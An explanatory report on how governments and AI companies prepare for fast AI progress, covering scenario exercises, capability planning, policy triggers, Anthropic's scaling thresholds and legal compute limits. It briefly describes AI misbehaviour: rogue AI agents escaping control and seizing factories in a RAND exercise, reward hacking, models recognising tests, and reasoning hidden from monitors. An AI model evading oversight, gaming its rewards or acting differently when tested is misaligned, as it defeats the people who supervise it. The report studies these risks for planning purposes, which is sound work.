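Documents show what an institution has told people it will do, but not whether staff follow the rules, whether they have time to apply them, or whether two experienced administrators would settle an unusual case over the phone. Poudyal left out anything behind a login, so a university with good internal procedures could look unprepared. A university could also look prepared because it published a good procedure that nobody uses.

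A test of documents is therefore better at showing where no one has authority to act than at predicting how an institution would respond. A missing rule matters even if staff would improvise well, because a student who wants to challenge an AI system's decision has to know whom to ask. Improvised answers may also differ between faculties.

The study also leaves out most of the response-time calculation. It scores whether a university could notice a change and revise its rules, but not how many months that would take. No university got the top score for this ability. Most had some form of review, but often had not specified what events should trigger it or who was responsible for it. Poudyal suggests comparing the scores with simulated decisions, interviews and records of real incidents, which would show whether universities with better documents also respond better.

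### Rehearsing a crisis with officials

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises test people instead of documents. Ten to 16 players spend two hours as senior American officials advising the president on an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months away. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players respond to a first set of events, then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and advise the president again. Notetakers record what the players needed to know and which powers and plans they lacked.

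*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one such crisis. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

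The players' advice depended on who they blamed. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both, so working out who was responsible delayed the response. The players looked for measures that would help regardless of who was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

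They were also unsure who could act. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but doubted that the government could do this. It would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Players said that the government had neither a plan for such a shutdown nor the means to carry one out.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says that it has already succeeded and asks for government support. The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing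 the government's normal processes. Bypassing them speeds up decisions but removes some of the checks that might catch a mistake, such as accepting a false claim to have built AGI.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third scenario, in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic. Across ten runs with 119 participants, the players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would shorten the time to detect.

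The programme is large. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. But the exercises are better at finding gaps than at measuring response times. A two-hour game can show that players want a shutdown plan, but not how many months an agency would need to write one. The scenario also determines some of the findings. The agents in the Robot Insurgency scenario have already spread worldwide by the second turn, so it isn't surprising that players found existing defences inadequate. Only 17 of the 50 players in that scenario's four runs were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts.

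The people able to act may work outside government. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, drew on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to study what businesses and civil society could do. They began from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because technical progress is faster than the policy cycle. A stress test's column for who could act should therefore include companies, insurers and other private bodies.

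### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a one-day workshop on AI and national security in Ottawa. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. The organisers' report, *AI National Security Scenarios* by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, uses three variables: how fast AI improves (five options), whether people can control it (two) and how many developers lead the field (three). Together they give 30 combinations.

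The organisers selected five scenarios. In one, AI progress stalls. In another, AI is advanced but not yet AGI, and society becomes dangerously dependent on it. In the other three, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is controlled by several rivals, by a single actor or by nobody. The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They considered control of superintelligence highly unlikely by 2030, but kept the two scenarios that assume it because some companies and policymakers are counting on such control.

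None of the five Ottawa scenarios includes AI that escapes control without being superintelligent. The organisers left this out because controlling less capable systems seemed more feasible. But the hacking incidents of 2026, in which AI agents far short of superintelligence attacked real organisations, resemble the missing scenario more than any of the five. A ministry that used only these scenarios would have prepared for losing control of a superintelligence but not for a smaller failure that could come first.

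Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide policies into two kinds. "No regrets" actions, such as better monitoring of AI incidents, help in most or all scenarios. "Necessary bets", such as the ability to stop anyone from building superintelligence, may be needed to prevent the worst outcome in one scenario. Planners would normally carry out the "no regrets" actions and only prepare the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may need to start both at once, because a bet that takes years to arrange would come too late if AI progress suddenly accelerated.

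This is the response-time argument again, and it is persuasive for bets that take few resources or are easy to undo. But some of the bets conflict. The report recommends removing regulations that slow AI adoption in the stall scenario, but international limits on adoption, if needed, in the scenario of dangerous dependence. A government would struggle to pursue both fully, so it would still have to judge which scenario was more likely or more harmful.

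### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

The RAND players and the Ottawa organisers produced long lists of things that governments should be able to do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to draw up such lists. Defence and emergency planners already use capability-based planning, in which they work out what a government would need to be able to do across many possible crises instead of which crisis is most likely.

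The paper cites the UK's experience with pandemics as a warning. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. The paper also criticises the register's underlying assessment for leaving out emerging risks that are more than two years away. If a new law takes two years, work on it would have to start as soon as the risk entered the assessment.

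Mengesha and colleagues first developed 28 crisis scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to cover a wide range of cases. They identified 65 capabilities, which they define as actions that a government can apply to a target, such as containing a deployed model.

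A rater answers three yes-or-no questions about each pairing of a capability and a scenario. Would the capability meet a need in this crisis? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? The rater then scores how effective the capability would be and how much harm it might do to others. The ratings stay separate, so each government can apply its own decision rule. A cautious government might keep only capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might look for those indispensable in the worst scenarios.

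The full grid has 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairings. The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues supplied the ratings themselves, with at most two for each capability. They present the results as illustrations. They judged that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But they judged that mobilising institutions could change the course of a crisis by itself in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model.

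Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²), so a government that is fairly good at everything could still fail in such a crisis. This also casts doubt on laws that require companies to report serious AI incidents to the state, because reports help only if some agency can work out what happened and stop it.

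Mengesha and colleagues criticise the British government's 2026 scenarios for describing possible futures without working out what the state would have to do in them. The criticism is accurate, but the missing detail partly reflects the scenarios' purpose. The Government Office for Science wrote broad scenarios for every department and left each to fill in the details. The health department's adaptation shows one way to do this. Mengesha and colleagues also acknowledge that exploring possible futures may be a necessary first step. The two approaches are compatible, since each crisis in their paper could occur in at least two of the five British scenarios, though most are closer to Take-Off than to Slow Burn.

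The capability list covers what a generic competent government would need, so each country would still need an audit of what its own government has. It also gives no guidance on when to invest. The list would differ if a team chose different classes of crisis. For example, the American government once derived a list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism, and the resulting list leaned heavily towards terrorism.

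### Searching many futures for failures

Four or five scenarios can miss the conditions under which a policy fails, and even 28 may not be enough. Robust decision making (RDM) uses a computer to test a policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. Analysts start with a proposed policy, a model of how it works and a definition of failure. They vary the uncertain factors, run the model each time, and look for conditions the failures share. They then change the policy to handle those conditions and run the simulations again. The results describe when the policy fails but don't estimate how likely failure is.

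A small version for the invented regulator needs only two uncertain factors. Suppose that models are now arriving at a rate of six a year and that this rate doubles every *d* months. The regulator will be able to switch to sampling after a response time of *T* months. The policy fails if the rate exceeds the inspectors' limit of ten a year before then:

6 × 2^(T/d) > 10

The table shows the result for 20 futures.

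| Response time | Doubles every 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | Fails | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| **12 months** | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| **24 months** | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| **36 months** | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The policy fails in 11 of the 20 futures, but the staff chose which values to include, so this doesn't mean failure is 55% likely. It is more useful to know that the policy fails whenever the response time is more than about 0.74 times the doubling time. A three-year response fails at all five growth rates, so the staff don't have to agree on how fast the number of models will grow to see that it is too slow. If they could cut the response time to three months, the policy would work at all five rates. The director would then have to decide whether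 the faster response is worth the cost, such as paying trained inspectors who may have little to do.

With two factors, a table is enough to show the pattern. Real studies vary many factors at once and use a program to search for the combination that best separates failures from successes. For instance, a team might find that a law fails mainly when AI progress is fast and most developers are abroad, regardless of public opinion. Officials could then rehearse a scenario that combines those two conditions and watch for signs that either is developing.

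Attempts to apply this approach to AI have so far used only parts of it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends RDM because people who disagree about the odds of a disaster can still compare how they would respond to one. It proposes that a public authority keep a registry of such responses, but doesn't simulate any. The later capability-planning paper by Mengesha and colleagues follows RDM's principles but uses people's ratings instead of a simulation.

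*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a simulation to test a rule for how much decision-making an organisation should hand over to AI when the AI's output is degraded, noisy, improving or reliable. The rule reduced the AI's authority when evidence about its performance got worse, and could restore it when the evidence improved. The simulation tests adaptability, but only under conditions chosen in advance, without searching for those that would make the rule fail. It also concerns decisions inside one organisation, which can respond almost immediately, unlike a regulator that has to wait for parliament.

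*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes simulation as one of the most underused tools in AI governance, and argues that it is valuable for revealing unintended consequences rather than for prediction. One likely reason it is underused is the lack of a good model. Flood planners can simulate a river using physics and decades of measurements, but nobody has a comparably well-tested model of how companies respond to AI rules or how a parliament behaves after a serious accident. If a regulator's simulation assumes that developers will keep submitting their AI systems honestly, running it repeatedly won't show what happens when they stop.

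Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several different models and working with the people the decision affects. The regulator could build one model in which developers cooperate and another in which they move abroad to avoid inspection. If slow legislation makes the policy fail in both, the director has a good reason to ask parliament for new powers now, even if her staff still disagree about the developers.

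## Deciding in advance what a signpost should trigger

If parliament let the regulator's director switch to sampling on her own authority, she could respond 17 months sooner. She would still have to decide when to use that power, and whether any steps should take effect without her approval. Planners who set a trigger settle those questions before the signpost appears, when nobody is yet under pressure.

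### From a review to an automatic response

The mildest trigger only requires somebody to reopen a plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume slow progress should revisit that assumption when AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. Planners could still disagree about when this has happened. By November 2026, the best models could finish about half of the test tasks that take a person a working week. If the length of the tasks they can finish half the time keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach three weeks in about six months. One planner would then say that the trigger had been met, while another would wait until models could do such projects reliably in real companies.

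A stronger trigger specifies the response but leaves a person to judge whether the condition has been met. Under Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy, for example, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards if it found that a model had passed a certain level of capability.

At the far end of the range, the response is automatic. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible source of "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps. Its developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous behaviour. The developer can argue for an exemption, but it must show that the model qualifies.

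An automatic response saves the time officials would spend deciding, but it also takes effect when the alarm is false. A trigger that goes off needlessly every other year does little harm if it leads to a meeting, but a great deal if it suspends sales. Automatic responses therefore suit cases where the measurement is reliable, delay is dangerous and the response is easy to undo. A regulator could also combine automatic and discretionary responses. For example, a model could be suspended automatically for 30 days, after which the suspension would lapse unless the director renewed it.

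### Adaptive policy pathways

A trigger covers only one switch of policy, but an institution may need several over ten or twenty years. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) describe a way to plan the whole sequence. They assume that every policy eventually stops meeting its objectives. The conditions under which this happens are the policy's "adaptation tipping point", and the date when those conditions arrive is its "sell-by date". The tipping point is the same in every scenario, but the sell-by date depends on how fast the world changes.

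Planners first define success in measurable terms. They then list possible actions, find the tipping point at which each would no longer meet the targets, and use scenarios to estimate when it would reach that point, which is its sell-by date. They combine the actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one stops being enough. The resulting diagram looks like a metro map, with alternative lines to the same destination and stations where planners can change lines. In one example map, the current policy misses its targets after four years. Two of the four alternatives would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Another would last only about five years, and the fourth would last the century unless one particular scenario occurred.

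Planners need only rough dates, such as an estimate that a policy will last between 40 and 60 years, and probably 50. They carry out the first actions now, take cheap steps to keep later actions possible, and watch signposts to decide when to switch.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the lower Rhine in the Netherlands. They defined success as no floods for 100 years, a water shortage no more than about once a decade, and no harm to nature. They estimated that the existing plan would last about 30 years and that improvements would add about ten. They also found that one choice could rule out another decades later. If the government protected the land around the IJsselmeer, a large lake, by installing powerful pumps and keeping the water at its present level, the government could no longer raise the lake to store more fresh water. The case was a simplified demonstration that relied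 partly on expert judgement, so the dates matter less than the procedure.

The signal to switch has to come before the tipping point, because the next action takes time to prepare. When the quantity being watched grows at a steady rate:

trigger level = tipping point / 2^(T/d)

Here *T* is the time from the signal until the next action takes effect, and *d* is the doubling time. The table illustrates this for the invented regulator. All its numbers are made up, and it is not a proposal.

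| Action | Tipping point | Time to prepare the next action | Signal if arrivals double every 12 months | Signal if they double every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every model with the present staff | 10 models a year | 15 months | 4 a year | 6 or 7 a year |
| Inspect every model with four times the staff | 40 a year | 13 months | 19 a year | 27 a year |
| Inspect a sample | 400 a year | 24 months | 100 a year | 200 a year |
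| License developers instead of inspecting models | Most developers are beyond the courts' reach | – | – | – |

Models already arrive at a rate of six a year. If that rate doubles every 12 months, the director should have started hiring when it passed four, so she is already late. If it doubles every 24 months, she has almost three months left to start. If she watched only for the tipping point, she would see no reason to hurry, because six is still below the limit of ten.

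The 13 months in the second row apply only if parliament has already given her the power to sample. Without that power, the switch takes 30 months, and with a 12-month doubling time she would have to start when only seven models a year were arriving. Obtaining the power early is a small step that keeps the switch available, much as leaving room beside a dyke allows engineers to raise it later.

How fast arrivals grow can also change which route is best. If arrivals double every six months, new inspectors who start work in 15 months will be overwhelmed about six weeks later. In that case, the director should skip the hiring and immediately prepare to sample. But she should check which options sampling would rule out, because if her trained inspectors leave for other jobs, she may be unable to return to full inspections after a serious accident.

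This pathway works because everyone can count models. But for many AI risks, planners do not know where a policy's tipping point lies and disagree about whether they have reached it.

### The dispute over trip wires

Sarma and colleagues ask for concrete triggers but warn against treating them as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional examinations, saturated benchmarks that were supposed to last for years and gained users at record speed, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They are cautious because capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance once they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would use indicators to structure regular assessments, without promising a particular response.

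The recommendation for triggers is compatible with the warning about trip wires, because a trigger for reassessment commits planners only to think again. The history is weaker evidence against trip wires than it looks, because no government had promised to act when a model passed a bar exam. Milestones had little effect when nobody had decided how to respond to them, which is a reason to decide in advance.

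Supporters of advance commitments argue that an organisation under commercial pressure will find reasons to delay a safeguard unless it has made that safeguard a condition of launching. Anthropic's experience gives them some support. In announcing its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic reviewed two and a half years of if-then commitments and reported that the policy had worked as a "forcing function" inside the company. It developed better filters for dangerous content to meet its own standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Anthropic was assessing its own policy, though it also admitted failures.

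The main failure concerned the thresholds, which Anthropic found far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

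In these unclear cases, Anthropic introduced the safeguards anyway. But the ambiguity weakened the case for asking rival companies and governments to act, which had been another purpose of the thresholds.

The policy faced a harder test when its next commitments looked burdensome. The original version left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, and Anthropic concluded that some of them might be impossible for one company to provide. In February 2026, before any model reached those levels, it rewrote the policy. It had promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take by itself from more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry. The company argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace.

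That argument may be right, but an advance commitment is supposed to withstand competitive pressure. A company that can rewrite its own trigger is bound only until the response would put it at too great a disadvantage. A trigger in law is harder to weaken, because Parliament is harder to persuade than a company's board, but a badly chosen one also takes longer to correct. A reasonable compromise is to commit firmly to the procedure and less firmly to the response. For instance, the regulator could be required to hold a review within 30 days of a signpost being reached, and to publish either a decision to act or its reasons for not acting.

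### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

One trigger in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets this threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI has automated research.

The second route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares that rate with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling.

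A doubled rate means two years of normal progress in one year. Suppose in a normal year, training computation grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Three versions of a securities filing, described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), show how hard Anthropic found it to recognise when it had met the threshold. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed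 from current ones. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Measurements alone would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which was a twofold acceleration in progress. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had already accelerated by a factor of 1.97. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's later estimate of about twofold was also too uncertain to show clearly whether the company had crossed it.

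The words "or expect" matter because benchmark scores describe research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them gives up lead time. Acting on expectations restores some of that time, but expectations are harder for anyone else to check. Zinner notes that METR could not publish its forecasts for future models because Anthropic had redacted them, and that the filing omits the models' identities and the amount of acceleration the company expects. The wording that allowed Anthropic to act early would also have allowed it to wait, and outsiders could not have shown that either decision was wrong.

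Meeting the threshold did not stop any training. Anthropic's plans for this stage include ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' conduct, and risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. It also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the industry, under which even a company's chief executive should be unable to get round the controls on internal AI systems, but it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Its goals for its own safety work are public but not binding.

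In practice, the trigger works more like a demand for reports and reviews than an automatic brake. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reported that, before the announcement, the company was considering changes to the policy to preserve human control over the development of new models. In a statement that ETV Bharat quoted on 6 November, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had also promised new safety measures and an analysis of how the company stood against its policy. A company that sees a threshold approaching has a chance to decide what it will do on reaching it, but Anthropic was still evaluating the implications when it announced that it had reached this one.

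### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, which their colleague Jakub Pachocki had proposed a week earlier.

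Perplexity equals e^loss, where loss is the pretraining loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit. It misses the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Reinforcement learning can greatly increase a model's ability without changing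 the underlying model's loss.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column lists their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
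| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure once it carries consequences, and to rely more on reinforcement learning if only pretraining has a limit. More reinforcement learning could make AI less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score or pursue goals that nobody intended. In Anthropic's recent automated tests, models with more pretraining behaved somewhat better, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models have become better at recognising tests, which makes these scores harder to interpret.

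Companies would also be hard to compare, because loss depends on the test data and on how text is split into tokens, as Mowshowitz points out, and no rival can use OpenAI's internal code. A single limit for all companies would require a shared test text that none of them had trained on, and someone independent to keep it secret.

OpenAI's choice still has a rationale, which Kaplan partly accepts. A model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. Loss may therefore track how hard a model is to supervise, even when it is a poor guide to what the model can do. Loss would also reflect some of the gains from using computation more efficiently, which limits on training computation would miss. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, writing in a personal capacity, argues that these gains account for much of the recent acceleration.

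Kaplan would combine several measures: capability benchmarks for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside the companies, and a waiting period before a new model helps to develop its successor. This combination is harder to game than a single number, but it is also harder to use as a trigger because somebody has to decide what to do when the measures disagree. The waiting period is an exception because it needs only a date and a definition of what counts as a new model, not a capability threshold.

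Whatever companies choose to measure, the limit would have to apply before release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published curve ends with three internal models from August, September and November that no customer had used, and that the November model is clearly better than the company's best public one.

### Thresholds in law

EU lawmakers expected the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold to become outdated, so they let the Commission change it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Such a change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, or designate an individual model that falls below the threshold.

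If the Commission needed six months to draft a change and nobody objected, the whole process would take about nine months. The computation used to train leading models has been growing four- to sixfold a year, so it takes 15 to 20 months to increase tenfold. The Commission could therefore keep the threshold up to date. The greater problem is deciding whether to raise or lower it. One reason to raise it is that a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models as training runs grow. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes only 10²⁵ about two years later, which is a reason to lower it.

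Figures from Anthropic suggest that the second problem has already arrived. McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, 机器之心 reports. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations. Some of the year's most capable models may therefore fall below a threshold meant to cover them. But the law also counts computation that a developer adds later, for instance through reinforcement learning, so some may still qualify.

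SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A revenue threshold is easy to audit and spares small companies the paperwork. But revenue measures a company's size rather than what its models can do, so a well-funded laboratory that trains a dangerous model but sells nothing would stay below the threshold.

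The state thresholds are also harder to update than the European one, because they are written into statute and only the legislature can change them. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. A company whose revenue grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's has done, can go from $50 million to $500 million in 12 months. California's threshold applies to revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that crosses it in January may not count as large until the following January.

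Both states also set deadlines for reporting serious safety incidents. New York allows 72 hours, and California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. These deadlines work as automatic triggers because they start running without any official's decision. They also stay useful longer than thresholds, because a 72-hour deadline means the same thing however capable models become, and legislators do not have to guess which capability will cause trouble. But the amount of harm that happens within the deadline can change. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, AI agents spread around the world within a week of the first attack, so a report on day 15 would have described a crisis that everybody already knew about.

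Of these rules, only the EU's threshold has a quick official process for updating it, and the incident deadlines need updating least. The revenue and computation thresholds in the American laws have neither advantage, so a slow legislature could leave them in place long after they stop identifying the companies and models that matter. None of the three laws alone gives its regulator much warning, because an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong and a computation threshold reveals little about what a model can do.

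### Rules for any speed of progress

Public bodies that use AI face a smaller version of the same problem. A court or tax office does not control how fast models improve, but it has to decide what to let them do. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a framework that should remain usable whether progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates substantially. It is meant for ministries, courts, regulators and other large public organisations, and has six parts:

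- a team that monitors what AI systems can do and how reliably they do it
- a classification of each use by type of risk, sector and how easily staff can reverse a mistake
- if-then controls that take effect automatically
- several layers of protection, so that no single safeguard has to be perfect
- a plan for each important project that covers workflow, training and who may overrule the AI
- a review every three or six months

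Xavier's if-then controls are trip wires, which puts Xavier on the supporters' side of the dispute over them. If a particular capability, pattern of incidents or sign of misuse appears, the organisation automatically restricts access, adds human oversight, orders an independent review or suspends the system. But Xavier doesn't give trigger values, and choosing those is the hard part of designing a trip wire.

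Suppose a benefits office uses AI to flag possible fraud. It could decide that a caseworker must check every flag before the office stops a payment if more than one in five flagged claims turns out to be honest in any month. This trigger works however fast AI progresses, because it measures mistakes in the office's own decisions rather than the general state of AI. The checking requirement is also easy to reverse. A trigger based on a frontier benchmark would have to be replaced regularly as models saturated one test after another.

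Other parts of the framework depend more on the speed of progress. Between half-yearly reviews, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 80% if it doubles every seven months, and more than triples if it doubles every 3.6 months. An organisation that wants the framework to keep working if progress accelerates should let a signpost trigger an early review, in addition to the scheduled ones. If progress is slow and the controls don't take effect for several years, managers may stop funding the monitoring team, leaving nobody to notice when progress resumes.

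Xavier describes the framework as a synthesis of earlier research and has not tested it. Xavier started from the requirement that it be usable at all three speeds, but has not yet shown that it is. An organisation could check this with little effort by taking one service, such as the benefits office's fraud system, and working out month by month which controls would take effect in each case, who would receive the warning and whether there would be enough caseworkers if several services had to return to human checks at once.

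## Evidence on whether the method works

If the invented regulator's director told parliament that her scenario exercise had worked, she could mean that her staff now thought more clearly about 2030, that they had chosen a better inspection policy, that one of the four scenarios had come close to what happened, or that the signposts had given them time to prepare. An exercise can succeed in one of these ways and fail in the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

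Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature on scenario planning describes how to do it and asserts that it works, but rarely offers robust evidence for the features recommended.

### Experiments on judgement

Scenario planning is often recommended to reduce overconfidence, because a manager who has imagined four futures should be less sure of any one of them. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested this with MBA students, who estimated quantities such as a firm's market share and gave a range around each estimate. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, indicating less confidence. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite. They asked psychology undergraduates for 50-year forecasts on subjects such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who had used one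 or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests two possible reasons for the conflict. The MBA students knew more about their subject, and only the later study had a control group. Schoemaker's study had none, so his students might have widened their ranges simply because they were asked the same question again. Neither result shows that judgement improved, because wider ranges are better only for people whose original ranges were too narrow.

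Schoemaker explains the benefit as using one bias to counteract another. People tend to find detailed stories too believable and so overestimate how likely they are, but the same tendency may get an overconfident manager to take an unfamiliar future seriously. The two errors cancel out only if they are about the same size, which the procedure doesn't ensure.

Phadnis and colleagues tested specialists instead of students. They ran one-day workshops at an American state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency, using freight transport scenarios that they had built with the two-axis method. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. They knew that the agencies would consider their advice for real 30-year plans. At the first two workshops, each expert filled in a questionnaire a few days beforehand, after working through one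 scenario, and again after hearing how the other groups had judged the same investments in their scenarios.

The experts at the state department assessed 16 possible investments, such as highways and rail lines, and those at the port assessed 15. By the end of the day, the state department experts had changed 55% of their judgements and the port experts had changed 69%. But they were about as confident as before, with average confidence at the port going from 81.1% to 81.4%.

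The scenarios affected which way people changed their minds. The table shows the judgements that the port experts changed after working through a single scenario.

| Group's view of the investment in that scenario | Changed judgements | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% | 37% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 31% | 69% |
| Neither | 156 | 48% | 52% |

The organisers had assigned the scenarios partly at random, and the experts' views tended to shift towards whatever worked well in the scenario they received. This is a reason for caution about single scenarios, because an official who reads only Take-Off, or only Europe 2031, may well be swayed in the same way.

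At both workshops, experts changed about 36% of the judgements they had been most certain of, compared with roughly 70% or more of the rest. Part of this gap is an artefact, because someone already certain that an investment is right cannot become more favourable. Even so, the gap raises some doubt about a method that is meant to help overconfident people.

The result most relevant to adaptability came from the federal agency, where 27 experts chose among four ways of funding each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects to allocating money to a kind of infrastructure, such as ports. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share favouring the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%.

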